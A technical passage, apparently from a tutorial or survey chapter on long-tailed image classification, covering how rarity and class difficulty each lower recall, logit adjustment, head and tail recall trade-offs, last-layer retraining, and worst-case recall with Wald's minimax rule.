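Shinde and colleagues conclude that entropy reflects intrinsic difficulty and not just sample size, but the correlation doesn't establish that because they did not hold class size constant. Their low-entropy examples are airplanes and cars, and their high-entropy examples are dogs and horses. In the standard construction of CIFAR-10-LT, classes shrink in alphabetical order, which leaves 5,000 airplanes and about 3,200 cars but only about 240 horses. On balanced CIFAR-10, the seven network variants recognise 93% to 95% of horses, against about 91% overall, so the horses' poor result on the long-tailed version probably comes from rarity. Dogs are a better example of difficulty because they score below average even on balanced data. Entropy is still useful for predicting which classes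 will fail, but it doesn't identify the cause.

Images can also be rare within their own class. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets*, labelled images in 12 datasets by 20 attributes, such as colour, shape and material, and ranked each image by how unusual its combination of attributes was for its class. Recognition worsened as the combinations became rarer. A rare colour alone did not reliably worsen recognition, perhaps because an oddly coloured object can have an ordinary shape. Even a class with 1,000 images can therefore include combinations with few examples, and some images that seem inherently hard to recognise may be hard because their combinations are rare, which class sizes don't show.

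### Telling the causes apart

The quickest way to check how many misses the decision rule causes is to subtract $\log\pi_y$ from the class scores and measure every recall again, which needs no retraining. Any recall that a rare class regains was lost to the decision rule. In the two-distribution example, this lowers the threshold to 1.24 and raises tail recall from about 25% to 65%, but reduces head recall. The decision rule therefore caused about 40 of the 75 misses per 100 tail items, and the overlap between the two distributions caused the other 35.

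Chen and Su (2026), in *SciLT*, provide a real case, though they applied the adjustment during training instead of afterwards. They grouped the findings in a set of chest X-rays by number of training images:

| Training loss | Common findings | Medium | Rare findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 31.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| With logit adjustment | 15.6% | 35.6% | 11.3% |

The network had been failing on the medium group largely because of that group's frequency. It improved somewhat on the rare group too, but still missed almost nine in ten of those images, so most of its failure on the rare group has another cause.

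A large drop from training recall to test recall shows that the network fails to generalise, but not whether the cause is the class's rarity or its difficulty. A large network can memorise a hard class as easily as a rare one, so both can have near-perfect training recall and poor test recall.

Retraining with equal class sizes shows whether a class is missed because it is rare or because it is hard to recognise. This means adding images where possible and otherwise cutting every class to the size of the smallest. Rarity is the cause if the class catches up with the others, and difficulty is the cause if it still comes last. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) made this comparison for wildlife pictures from Kenya. Unbalanced training generally raised recall for common species and lowered it for rare ones, mostly by about 5% to 10%. Impala,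 zebra and elephant did better with unbalanced data, and buffalo, camel and warthog did worse. A much larger gap between two species would suggest that they differ in difficulty. However, cutting classes down may leave the network with too few images to learn good features for any class.

The confusion matrix also gives evidence of the cause, because different causes send errors to different classes. Cui and colleagues show that once training has converged, the probabilities a network gives to a class add up, over the training set, to the number of examples in that class. Any probability the class receives on images of other classes is therefore missing from its own images. On ImageNet-LT, this misplaced probability goes to the common classes whatever the image shows, while on balanced ImageNet it goes to the hard classes, mostly on images of other hard classes.

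When the decision rule is at fault, the network rarely predicts the failing class and labels its images as common classes. The bitterns in the first example fit this description, since they make up 1% of the photographs but 0.4% of the predictions. With a hard class, the network tends to predict the class about as often as it appears, but the class and one or two similar ones are mistaken for each other, as cats and dogs are.

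Both patterns appear in *WBCBench 2026* (2026), a competition in classifying white blood cells. It scored each class by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and averaged the scores over the ten best entries. Plasma cells, with 15 test images, averaged only 0.15 because most entries never predicted that class. Band neutrophils had 138 test images and still averaged only 0.42. They are an intermediate stage of a developing cell, and the entries confused them with the neighbouring stages. More images would probably help with plasma cells, but they won't create a clear boundary between band neutrophils and the neighbouring stages, because the cells develop gradually.

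Methods made for imbalance do little for this kind of class. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* that many long-tailed losses adjust for class frequency, so they reduce to ordinary cross-entropy when all frequencies are equal. Their own loss enforces wider margins for classes with more varied features. On balanced CIFAR-100, it raised mean recall from 56.7% to 61.9% in the hardest third of the classes and from 84.5% to 85.9% in the easiest third. Cui and colleagues got a similar result on ImageNet with data augmentation, which alters or mixes the training images, gaining 4.7 points in the hardest third and 1.4 in the easiest. Giving the hard classes more weight in the loss added about 2 points in the hardest third but slightly lowered overall accuracy.

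### What pretraining changes

When a rare class has only five images, a network can also draw on what it learned in pretraining. It is first trained on a large general collection, then adapted to the task by fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a 2021 model trained on about 400 million images paired with text from the web. The table compares their results with those of LiVT, which uses the same network design without CLIP. Each figure is the mean recall for a group of classes, divided by number of training images with cut-offs at 100 and 20.

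| Dataset | Method | Head | Medium | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Without CLIP | 73.6% | 56.4% | 41.0% |
| | With CLIP | 79.9% | 76.1% | 71.7% |
| Places-LT | Without CLIP | 48.1% | 40.6% | 27.5% |
| | With CLIP | 50.8% | 52.0% | 51.6% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Without CLIP | 78.9% | 76.5% | 74.8% |
| | With CLIP | 73.0% | 79.1% | 80.8% |

The gap between head and tail shrinks from 33 points to 8 on ImageNet-LT and disappears on Places-LT. On iNaturalist the tail classes overtake the head classes, which lose 6 points. These changes can't be attributed to pretraining alone, because Shi and colleagues also used logit adjustment. Zhu and colleagues found a smaller effect with plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100-LT. Pretraining raised tail recall from 15.2% to 50.5%, but head recall also rose, from 68.2% to 90.5%, so the gap only narrowed from 53 points to 40.

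The method of fine-tuning also affects recall on rare classes. When Shi and colleagues updated all of CLIP's weights, head recall rose, but tail recall fell so much that overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 71.6%, compared with 73.6% when they trained only a new last layer. The features of tail-class training images had drifted away from those of the test images, which is the $\zeta_y$ problem again. Updating less than 1% of the weights avoided most of this drift.

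Pretraining probably helps because classes with five images in ImageNet-LT are not rare on the web. Shi and colleagues left out one pretrained model on ImageNet-LT because its training classes overlapped with the benchmark's. Without fine-tuning, CLIP could place iNaturalist photographs in the right kingdom or phylum but did poorly at naming the species, presumably because web captions help less with that.

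Chen and Su test the same idea on medical images, which are less like the images found on the web. With logit adjustment, a fine-tuned CLIP model had a mean recall of 72.4% on skin lesions, compared with 65.9% for a smaller network trained from scratch. On chest X-rays, its mean recall was 20.8%, below the smaller network's 24.6%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a general image model has already learned a rare X-ray finding.

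Pretraining helps less with class difficulty. On balanced ImageNet, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues measured a gap between the easiest and hardest thirds of the classes of 36 points for a network trained from scratch, 34 for a fine-tuned CLIP model and 32 for a model pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images, although these networks also differ in design. Cui and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP on ImageNet without fine-tuning, and both had zero recall on at least one class. Shi and colleagues report only group means for their fine-tuned version, and a tail mean of 71.7% is possible even if up to 28% of the tail classes have zero recall.

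## Head recall, tail recall and the trade between them

Shi and colleagues report a tail mean of 71.7% for CLIP on the ImageNet-LT classes with fewer than 20 training images. A different cut-off would change which classes are averaged, and so change the figure. Any claim that a method helps the tail or does not harm the head therefore depends on the cut-off. Gains in the tail can also add errors elsewhere, because a classifier with fixed scores can recognise more rare examples only by predicting rare classes more often, and some of those predictions will be wrong.

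### Where the head ends

The usual scheme sorts classes by their number of training images: Many (over 100), Medium (20 to 100) and Few (under 20). Papers often call the first group the head and the last the tail. Because the cut-offs are fixed numbers, the groups differ in size from one dataset to the next. Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, give these counts:

| Dataset | Many | Medium | Few | Few as a share of all classes |
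|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT (ratio 100) | 35 | 35 | 30 | 30% |
| ImageNet-LT | 385 | 479 | 136 | 14% |
| Places-LT | 131 | 163 | 71 | 19% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 842 | 4,076 | 3,224 | 40% |

The cut-offs don't work on CIFAR-10-LT, where even the smallest class has 50 images at an imbalance ratio of 100. The researchers instead call the four smallest of the ten classes the tail. The largest of those four has about 230 training images, which would put it in the head on any of the datasets above.

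In *Training Over-parameterized Models with Non-decomposable Objectives*, Narasimhan and Menon (2021) define the head as the largest 90% of classes and the tail as the smallest 10%. Rangwani and colleagues do the same with their 100-class datasets. On CIFAR-100-LT, the tail is then ten classes with five to seven training images each, and a class with ten images belongs to the head.

Other papers use different cut-offs between head and tail. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) defines the tail as the last 25%, 50% or 75% of classes. For each definition it measures the "false head rate", the share of tail examples that the classifier assigns to a head class. Unlike tail recall, this rate ignores confusion between tail classes. Dong and Zhong (2026), in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, sort cells into types by their gene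 activity and call a type rare if it makes up less than 5% of the training set. In one of their three datasets, the smallest type has about 70 training cells, so it would count as Medium under the image cut-offs.

Under any of these splits, head recall and tail recall are unweighted averages over the classes in the group. Write H for the set of head classes, T for the set of tail classes, and |H| and |T| for the number of classes in each:

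$$r_H=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H} r_i,\qquad r_T=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T} r_i .$$

Mean recall over all classes is the average of head recall and tail recall, weighted by the number of classes in each group. With the 90/10 split it is $0.9\,r_H+0.1\,r_T$, so raising tail recall by ten points raises mean recall by one point if head recall stays the same.

### What a group average conceals

Suppose that the tail of a bird dataset has five species, and that three classifiers have these recalls on them:

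| Classifier | Bittern | Crake | Smew | Dotterel | Wryneck | Tail recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 38% | 40% | 42% | 45% | 40% |
| B | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| C | 0% | 25% | 45% | 65% | 90% | 45% |

A and B have the same tail recall, although B never recognises a bittern. C has the best tail recall of the three, and a paper could fairly report a five-point improvement over A, even though C also misses every bittern.

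One real case is Dong and Zhong's dataset from patients with multiple sclerosis, which has 18 cell types, 11 of them rare. With plain cross-entropy, mean recall on the rare types was 59.6%, averaged over three pretrained networks. Two of the rare types had only three training cells each, and the networks almost always missed them. One network, scGPT, correctly labelled nine of the 116 test cells from these two types. Changing the training loss did not help. With LDAM, the best-known margin loss, scGPT labelled seven correctly.

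The results were different for microglia, another rare type in the same dataset. With cross-entropy, scGPT recognised them fairly well, but the other two networks had an F1 of zero. A loss that gave rare types more weight raised the F1 of one of those two to between 0.84 and 0.87. The average of 59.6% therefore combines types that need more data, types that need a different loss and types that were already recognised well.

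Group averages can also direct attention to the wrong classes. Du and Wu plotted the recall of every class in CIFAR-100-LT and found that some Few classes have higher recall than some classes in the Many or Medium groups. A researcher who watches only tail recall won't notice when a common class is failing, as with the wild boar in the Missouri pictures.

Grouping classes is practical because figures for single classes are noisy. Zhu, Raman and colleagues built an index of imbalance that divides by training recall, and they computed it for groups because a single class can have zero training recall while its group's average is positive. Grouping makes the index more stable, but the index can't show that a class within the group has zero training recall.

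### Moving the boundary

In the example with one score per item, 99% of items belong to the head class and 1% to the tail class, and the classifier predicts "tail" above a threshold. Each group is a single class, so averaging across classes can't hide the trade. Lowering the threshold relabels every item whose score lies between the old and new thresholds, which makes the tail items among them correct and the head items wrong. It therefore never lowers tail recall or raises head recall. Plotting one recall against the other for every threshold gives a curve. *Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry* (2026) calls this trade the "seesaw dilemma".

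The tail recall gained per unit of head recall lost depends on the threshold, and equals the density ratio $p(x\mid \text{tail})/p(x\mid \text{head})$ at that point. At 3.32, the threshold that maximises accuracy, this ratio is 99, so lowering the threshold slightly raises tail recall by about 99 times as much as it reduces head recall. Accuracy does not improve, because head items are 99 times as common.

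Mean recall counts both classes equally, so it keeps rising until the exchange rate is one for one:

$$\varphi(t)=\tfrac12\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{t-2}{2}\right),\qquad\text{or}\qquad 3t^2+4t-4=8\ln 2 .$$

The positive solution is t ≈ 1.24, where head recall is 89% and tail recall is 65%. Below that threshold, each point gained in tail recall lowers head recall by more than a point. At a threshold of zero, tail recall is 84% but head recall is only 50%, and their mean has dropped from 77% to 67%.

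Head recall trades off against tail recall because the distributions of the two classes overlap. Rangwani and colleagues give an example of two classes whose distributions do not overlap. The best boundary then lies in the gap between them, whichever class matters more to the designer, and both recalls are 100%.

### Logit adjustment by class frequency

With more than two classes there is no single threshold to move, but shifting the class scores has the same effect. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, take a network trained in the ordinary way, with score $f_y(x)$ for class y, and predict

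$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_y\;\bigl[f_y(x)-\tau\log\pi_y\bigr].$$

The logarithm of a small frequency is a large negative number, so subtracting it raises the scores of rare classes most. The strength τ sets how far. At τ = 0 the formula leaves the network's predictions alone, and at τ = 1 it removes the whole effect of class frequency, which is the correction described earlier. If the network's probabilities are accurate, the rule for any τ is the one that maximises

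$$\sum_i \pi_i^{\,1-\tau}\,r_i .$$

This sum is accuracy at τ = 0 and K times mean recall at τ = 1. For τ between 0 and 1, common classes still count for more than rare ones, but by a smaller factor than in accuracy. *Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024), a paper on labelling the actions in videos, describes τ as controlling the trade-off between balanced and skewed errors.

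Here is the dial applied to the two-distribution example (ignoring, as before, a second threshold far below zero):

| Strength τ | Threshold | Head recall | Tail recall | Mean recall | Tail precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.32 | 99.95% | 25% | 63% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 2.91 | 99.8% | 32% | 66% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 2.46 | 99.3% | 41% | 70% | 37% |
| 0.75 | 1.92 | 97.3% | 52% | 74% | 16% |
| 1 | 1.24 | 89.2% | 65% | 77% | 6% |

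In theory τ = 1 gives the best mean recall, but this assumes accurate probabilities, and neural networks are often overconfident. If a network's score differences are all twice as large as they should be, the correction must also double, so the right setting is τ = 2. Menon and colleagues therefore suggest either tuning τ on held-out data or training the network to give better probabilities.

They also build the adjustment into training. The loss for an example of class y becomes

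$$-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x)+\tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+\tau\log\pi_j}} ,$$

and the classifier predicts from the plain scores $f_y(x)$ afterwards. The sign is reversed because the added term now works as a handicap. A rare class starts each comparison with a lower score, so the network has to learn a higher $f_y$ to make up for it. With τ = 1 this is the same loss as Balanced Softmax, the "BSCE" in Du and Wu's audit. Using both corrections at once would count class frequency twice.

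Menon and colleagues report errors averaged over classes, which convert to these mean recalls:

| Dataset | No adjustment | Afterwards, τ = 1 | Afterwards, best τ | In training, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 72.8% | 77.4% | 80.9% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 38.4% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet-LT | 46.9% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 61.3% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.4% |

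Most of the gain comes from a correction that needs no retraining. Tuning τ matters only on CIFAR-10-LT. The "best τ" was chosen after seeing the results, so the figures in that column are slightly optimistic.

An older way to favour rare classes is to rescale each class's weights in the last layer instead of shifting its score. This relies on common classes having larger weights, which Menon and colleagues found to be true when the network is trained with SGD with momentum but not with Adam. Also, if a rare class has a negative score and another class has a positive one, no positive scaling can give the rare class the highest score. On iNaturalist, full-strength rescaling gave a mean recall of 52.0%, well below that of the unadjusted network, although a tuned version reached 65.9%.

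Zhu, Raman and colleagues trained a separate network on Places-LT for each of several strengths above 1 and measured test recall by group:

| Strength τ | Many | Medium | Few | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 35.5% | 28.9% | 20.4% | 29.6% |
| 1.2 | 35.5% | 29.7% | 23.8% | 30.6% |
| 1.3 | 34.9% | 29.9% | 24.7% | 30.7% |
| 1.4 | 33.1% | 29.6% | 26.1% | 30.1% |
| 1.5 | 32.0% | 29.3% | 27.8% | 30.0% |
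| 1.6 | 31.2% | 29.7% | 29.4% | 30.2% |

From top to bottom, recall rises nine points on the Few classes and falls just over four on the Many classes, while mean recall moves by only about one point. The researchers chose 1.3 because it has the highest mean. Someone who cared more about rare scenes could choose 1.6 and would lose half a point of mean recall. The researchers selected the strength by test recall, which slightly exaggerates its advantage, but they found that τ = 1 was not the best of the tested settings on most of their datasets.

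Tuning τ also has limits on Places-LT. At τ = 1.6, recall on the Few classes is 87% for training images but 29% for new ones, and no offset will close that gap.

Whether the trade shows up can depend on how the classes are grouped. Narasimhan and Menon trained with τ = 1 on CIFAR-100-LT and raised mean recall from 44.4% to 48.9% and tail recall from 7.6% to 20.0%. By the 90/10 formula, head recall must have risen too, from about 48.5% to 52.1%. But that head includes 90 of the 100 classes, many of which had few images, so its average can hide a loss in the most common classes. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, made the same comparison on this dataset with three groups. Recall rose from 9.9% to 19.9% in the rarest group and from 36.2% to 40.4% in the middle one, but fell from 65.9% to 61.9%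 in the most common one.

The formula adjusts for class frequency but not for difficulty. It lowers the scores of common classes relative to rare ones, even when the common classes are hard to recognise, like those in Du and Wu's plot. This can worsen performance on those hard classes.

### The cost in precision

Head and tail recall do not show tail precision, the share of tail predictions that are correct. In the example, tail precision drops from 85% at the accuracy-maximising threshold to 6% at the threshold that maximises mean recall. Among 10,000 items, the first threshold produces about 30 tail predictions, of which 25 are right. The second produces about 1,130, of which 65 are right. Moving to the second threshold catches 40 more tail items but adds more than 1,000 false alarms, and accuracy falls from 99.2% to 89.0%.

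The 11-point loss in head recall is more serious than it looks beside the 40-point gain in tail recall, because 11% of 9,900 head items is far more than the whole tail class. Most of the added false alarms come as τ approaches 1. Raising τ from 0 to 0.5 finds 15 or 16 more tail items and adds about 65 false alarms, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 finds 13 more and adds about 800.

This low tail precision doesn't show up on the standard benchmarks because their test sets are balanced. If head and tail items were equally common in the example, tail precision at the lower threshold would be 86% instead of 6%, with the same recalls.

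Dong and Zhong measured both precision and recall on cell data that were not artificially balanced. They compared six losses across three networks and three datasets. Logit adjustment raised mean recall on the rare types in every dataset, for example from 61.0% to 68.5% on the one with 11 cell types. It also had the lowest precision on rare types. Precision varied across the six losses by 10.6 points on rare types, but by only 1.1 points on common types.

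In their experiments, the class-balanced loss of Cui, Jia and colleagues, which gives examples of rare classes more weight, raised recall on rare types by 5.4 points, about as much as logit adjustment did. It also raised precision by 3.1 points, whereas logit adjustment lowered it. They used one benchmark with default settings and tested logit adjustment only at τ = 1, so a gentler adjustment might have compared better. Dong and Zhong advise reserving logit adjustment for cases where missing a rare example is worse than a false alarm. An ecologist looking for a rare animal might be willing to check 1,130 pictures to find 65 of it, but people would soon ignore a system that sent an automatic alert for each picture.

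### When both recalls can rise

Better scores shift the whole trade-off curve, so head and tail recall can both rise. If a better network raised the average tail score in the example from 2 to 3 and changed nothing else, the threshold for the highest mean recall would move to 1.42. Head recall would be 92% and tail recall 79%, both higher than before because the distributions overlap less. Tail precision would still be only about 9%, since head items remain 99 times as common.

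This suggests a test of whether a method improves the scores or only moves the boundary. Changing the offsets on a fixed set of scores can raise mean recall only up to a maximum, so a method that exceeds it must have improved the scores. A gain in tail recall alone doesn't show this, because moving the boundary can also produce one.

Menon and colleagues replaced a 50-layer network with a 152-layer one of the same family, keeping τ = 1 in training. Mean recall on iNaturalist rose from 66.4% to 68.9%, and then to 69.9% with longer training. On ImageNet-LT, the larger network added only one point.

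Pretraining usually improves recall on both head and tail classes. In the earlier comparison, the fine-tuned CLIP model had higher recall on both than the network without CLIP, except on the head classes of iNaturalist. Chen and Su, who saw the same pattern, attribute the exception to that dataset's 8,000 or so finely divided species. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) reports that a new fine-tuning method beat earlier ones on ImageNet-LT by a further 1.4 points on the tail and 0.8 on the head. These gains are small, but shifting the boundary could not improve head and tail together.

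### Retraining only the last layer

A middle course between shifting the scores and learning new features is to keep the features and retrain the last layer. To test how much this recovers, Terven and colleagues first trained a whole network with Balanced Softmax. They then froze everything except the last layer and trained that for another 40 epochs (an epoch is normally one pass through the training data) on batches that drew classes with equal probability. They kept the same loss function. Their last layer scores a class by the angle between the image's features and a direction representing the class, so retraining could only change those directions.

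The table gives recall before and after retraining, averaged over three runs, with an imbalance ratio of 100 for the two CIFAR datasets:

| Dataset | Many | Medium | Few | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 88.8% → 87.3% | 72.0% → 74.1% | 64.3% → 70.2% | 75.7% → 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 61.9% → 57.2% | 40.4% → 41.0% | 19.9% → 25.1% | 40.7% → 41.1% |
| ImageNet-LT | 63.6% → 54.5% | 51.4% → 48.5% | 38.2% → 45.1% | 51.0% → 49.4% |
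| Places-LT | 36.8% → 26.2% | 27.5% → 30.5% | 18.6% → 28.4% | 27.6% → 28.4% |

The Few classes gained on all four datasets and at the other imbalance ratios that the researchers tried on CIFAR, while the Many classes lost every time. On ImageNet-LT the losses outweighed the gains, and on Places-LT the Many classes had the lowest recall of the three groups after retraining. Retraining takes 7% to 9% of the original training time on the two large datasets and doesn't slow the classifier in use.

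"Few" here appears to mean roughly the rarest third of the classes. If so, the 45.1% on ImageNet-LT is not comparable with other papers' results for classes with fewer than 20 images. Terven and colleagues describe the usual cut-offs at 100 and 20 images, which split ImageNet-LT into groups of 385, 479 and 136 classes. Weighting the group recalls by those sizes gives an overall recall of 54.3% before retraining, not 51.0%, whereas three groups of equal size give 51.05%. The same check points to equal thirds on CIFAR-100-LT and Places-LT.

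Terven and colleagues conclude that part of the remaining tail error lies in the last layer and not in the features. Their experiment supports this in that the same features allowed higher tail recall. It is less clear that retraining did better than adjusting τ further would have. Mean recall rose by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10-LT but by less than one point on CIFAR-100-LT and Places-LT, and Zhu, Raman and colleagues got gains of about that size on Places-LT by changing τ. Terven and colleagues did not compare the retrained network with the first-stage network using a tuned offset for each class.

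A further experiment by Terven and colleagues shows that mean recall can stay almost the same despite such changes. They added artificial training points near the boundary between each class and its closest rival, hoping to define the rare classes better. On CIFAR-100-LT, mean recall fell only from 41.1% to 40.9%, but recall on the Few classes fell from 25.1% to 20.7%. They attribute this drop to the closest rival of a rare class often being a common one, so that the artificial points pulled the rare class's direction back towards the head.

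## The worst-case recall objective

Because mean recall can hold steady while the rarest classes lose ground, a designer who wants to protect the worst class can set the mean aside and aim at the lowest recall directly. Write h for a classifier and $r_i[h]$ for its recall on class i. The objective is then

$$\max_h \; \min_i \; r_i[h] .$$

Under the worst-case recall objective, a classifier's score is its recall on the class it recognises worst, and the best classifier is the one with the highest score. The bird classifier with recalls of 98%, 70% and 20% scores 20%, and the one with 99%, 80% and 0% scores zero. A classifier that recognised 60% of every species would beat both, although its accuracy would be only 60%.

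### Why the minimum is not an average

Accuracy is an average over examples in which each correct label scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0. Mean recall is also an average over examples if a correct label on class i scores $1/(K\pi_i)$ instead. But Narasimhan and Menon call the lowest recall non-decomposable, meaning that it can't be written as a sum of errors on individual examples.

The lowest recall cannot be written as an average of scores that each depend only on one photograph and its predicted label. Suppose a classifier labels two photographs of herons and two of bitterns. If the lowest recall were such an average, correcting a mislabelled bittern would change it by the same amount whatever labels the herons had. But if both herons are labelled correctly and both bitterns incorrectly, correcting one bittern raises the lowest recall from zero to 50%. If the herons are also mislabelled,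 the same correction leaves it at zero.

This matters because networks learn from small batches. The average loss on a random batch is a fair estimate of the average loss on the whole training set, so each batch moves the weights in roughly the right direction. But the lowest recall in a batch is a poor estimate of the lowest recall on the training set, because many batches contain no examples of a rare class. In the bird collection, where 1% of the photographs show bitterns, a random batch of 32 contains none about 72% of the time.

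### Multipliers and the gain matrix

The way round this uses multipliers, which are non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ that sum to one. A weighted average of the recalls can't be lower than the smallest recall, and it equals the smallest recall when the worst class has all the weight. The lowest recall is therefore the smallest weighted average that any choice of multipliers can produce, and the objective becomes

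$$\max_h \; \min_{\lambda} \; \sum_i \lambda_i\, r_i[h] .$$

This is a saddle-point problem. A saddle point is a classifier h and a set of multipliers λ such that changing h alone cannot raise the sum and changing λ alone cannot lower it.

The new form helps because the sum is easy to handle while λ stays fixed. Since $r_i = C_{ii}/\pi_i$,

$$\sum_i \lambda_i r_i=\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\pi_i}\,C_{ii}=\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,C_{ij},\qquad G_{ii}=\frac{\lambda_i}{\pi_i},\quad G_{ij}=0 \text{ for } i\neq j .$$

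G is the gain matrix, a table of rewards for each pair of true class i and predicted class j. A correctly labelled example of class i earns $\lambda_i/\pi_i$, a wrongly labelled one earns nothing, and the sum is the average earnings per example. This is cost-sensitive learning, the standard name for problems in which some errors cost more than others. For the first bird classifier, three choices of multipliers recover three familiar measures:

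| Multipliers (sparrow, heron, bittern) | Gain for a correct label | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 1, 1, 1 | 94.7%, its accuracy |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.37, 3.7, 33.3 | 62.7%, its mean recall |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 100 | 20%, its lowest recall |

The gain matrix is diagonal here because only correct labels count towards recall. To reward near misses, an ecologist could add a small off-diagonal gain for labelling a wild turkey "unidentified bird".

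Now suppose that the classifier knows the probability $p(y\mid x)$ of each class for an input x. If it answers y, it earns $\lambda_y/\pi_y$ with probability $p(y\mid x)$ and otherwise nothing. The best response to a given λ is therefore

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_y \;\frac{\lambda_y}{\pi_y}\,p(y\mid x).$$

By Bayes' theorem, $p(y\mid x)/\pi_y$ is proportional to $p(x\mid y)$, so the same rule picks the class with the largest $\lambda_y\,p(x\mid y)$. This is the earlier accuracy-maximising rule with $\lambda_y$ in place of $\pi_y$. The multipliers are therefore a set of class proportions, and the best response to them is the most accurate classifier for a dataset with those proportions.

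The rule subtracts $\log\pi_y$ from the score of class $y$ and adds $\log\lambda_y$. Logit adjustment with strength τ does the same with $\lambda_y$ proportional to $\pi_y^{1-\tau}$. In *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, Choi and Seo (2025) object to such corrections because they depend only on how common each class is. If some rare classes overlap heavily and others are well separated, a boost based on class size may do little for the ones that overlap.

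A class can have low recall even when it is no rarer than the others. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three equally common classes, whose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means −1, 0 and 1. The most accurate rule puts its boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5. It recognises 69.1% of each outer class but only 38.3% of the middle one, which overlaps with a class on each side. Logit adjustment has no effect at any value of τ, because the class frequencies are equal. Multiplying the class probabilities by about 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 moves the boundaries out to ±0.80 and makes all three recalls 57.8%. Mean recall drops by about one point, from 58.9%, while the lowest recall rises by more than 19 points.

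### The accuracy guaranteed under any class mix

The lowest recall also has a meaning for someone who cares only about accuracy but doesn't know where the classifier will be used. Let $q_i$ be the frequency of class i in use, and assume that the examples within each class stay the same in kind. Accuracy in use is then $\sum_i q_i r_i$. Replacing every recall by the smallest one can only lower this sum, so

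$$\sum_i q_i r_i \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i \min_j r_j \;=\; \min_j r_j ,$$

because the frequencies sum to one. The two sides are equal when every example belongs to the worst class. The lowest recall is therefore the accuracy that the classifier guarantees under every possible class mix, and no higher figure would be safe.

The guarantee is overly conservative because it covers a place where every bird is a bittern, and no such place exists. Of the two bird classifiers, the one with recalls of 98%, 70% and 20% has the better guarantee, 20% against zero. But the other is more accurate in the original collection (96.3% against 94.7%) and at the marsh with 10% bitterns (83.4% against 81.8%). If there are two sparrows for every heron, as at the marsh, bitterns would have to make up more than one bird in six before the classifier with the better guarantee was also more accurate.

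Worst-case recall also gives no guarantee when the examples within a class change. The lowest recall measured on the original wildlife pictures would not have guaranteed any level of recall for the horses in the new collection, which looked different.

### Wald's minimax rule

Abraham Wald formalized this kind of reasoning in 1939. According to the entry *Abraham Wald* in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences (2008), he was the first to formally treat estimation and hypothesis testing as one problem of making decisions under uncertainty. A decision rule's risk is its expected loss in a given state of the world. Wald proposed choosing the rule whose maximum risk across states is smallest, now known as the minimax rule. If the state of the world is the true class, and the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, then the risk for each class is one minus its recall.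 The minimax rule is therefore the classifier that maximizes the lowest recall of any class.

Wald saw the appeal of minimising an average risk instead, weighted by how probable each state is, but doubted that anyone could meaningfully put numbers on such beliefs. A classifier's designer is better placed, because the training set supplies a class frequency for every class. As a matter of accuracy, then, the case for the minimax rule depends on how little the designer trusts those frequencies to hold in use. (There may also be moral reasons to prefer it, which don't depend on uncertainty about the class mix.)

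The same 1939 paper contains the idea of a least favourable distribution, which for a classifier is a class mix. It is easy to confuse with the mix that is worst for one particular classifier. A collection of nothing but bitterns is the worst case for the first bird classifier, but it is trivial for a designer who knows what is in it, since answering "bittern" every time gives perfect accuracy. The least favourable mix is the one on which even the best classifier for that mix does badly. Write

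$$V(\lambda)=\max_h \sum_i \lambda_i r_i[h]$$

for the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach when the class mix is λ. The least favourable mix is the λ that makes V smallest. V equals 1 at every mix with only one class and is never higher in between, because it is convex, or bowl-shaped. Gilet, Guyomard and colleagues (2023), in *Multiclass Minimax Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, use this property in terms of errors. They look for the class mix at which the smallest achievable error rate peaks, and then adopt the best classifier for that mix.

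According to *Least-favourable distribution* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, practical work usually aims at the minimax decision, and the least favourable mix is mainly a means of finding it. The mix therefore need not be one we expect to meet in the field. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions, using theorems about two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. He also dropped an earlier continuity requirement, so the theory covered losses of 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one. Finding the minimax decision through a least favourable mix also requires that such a mix exist. Lehmann (1952), in *On the Existence of Least Favorable Distributions*, weakened the conditions for this when there are finitely many possible decisions, as there are for a classifier with a fixed list of classes.

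### Agnostic learning

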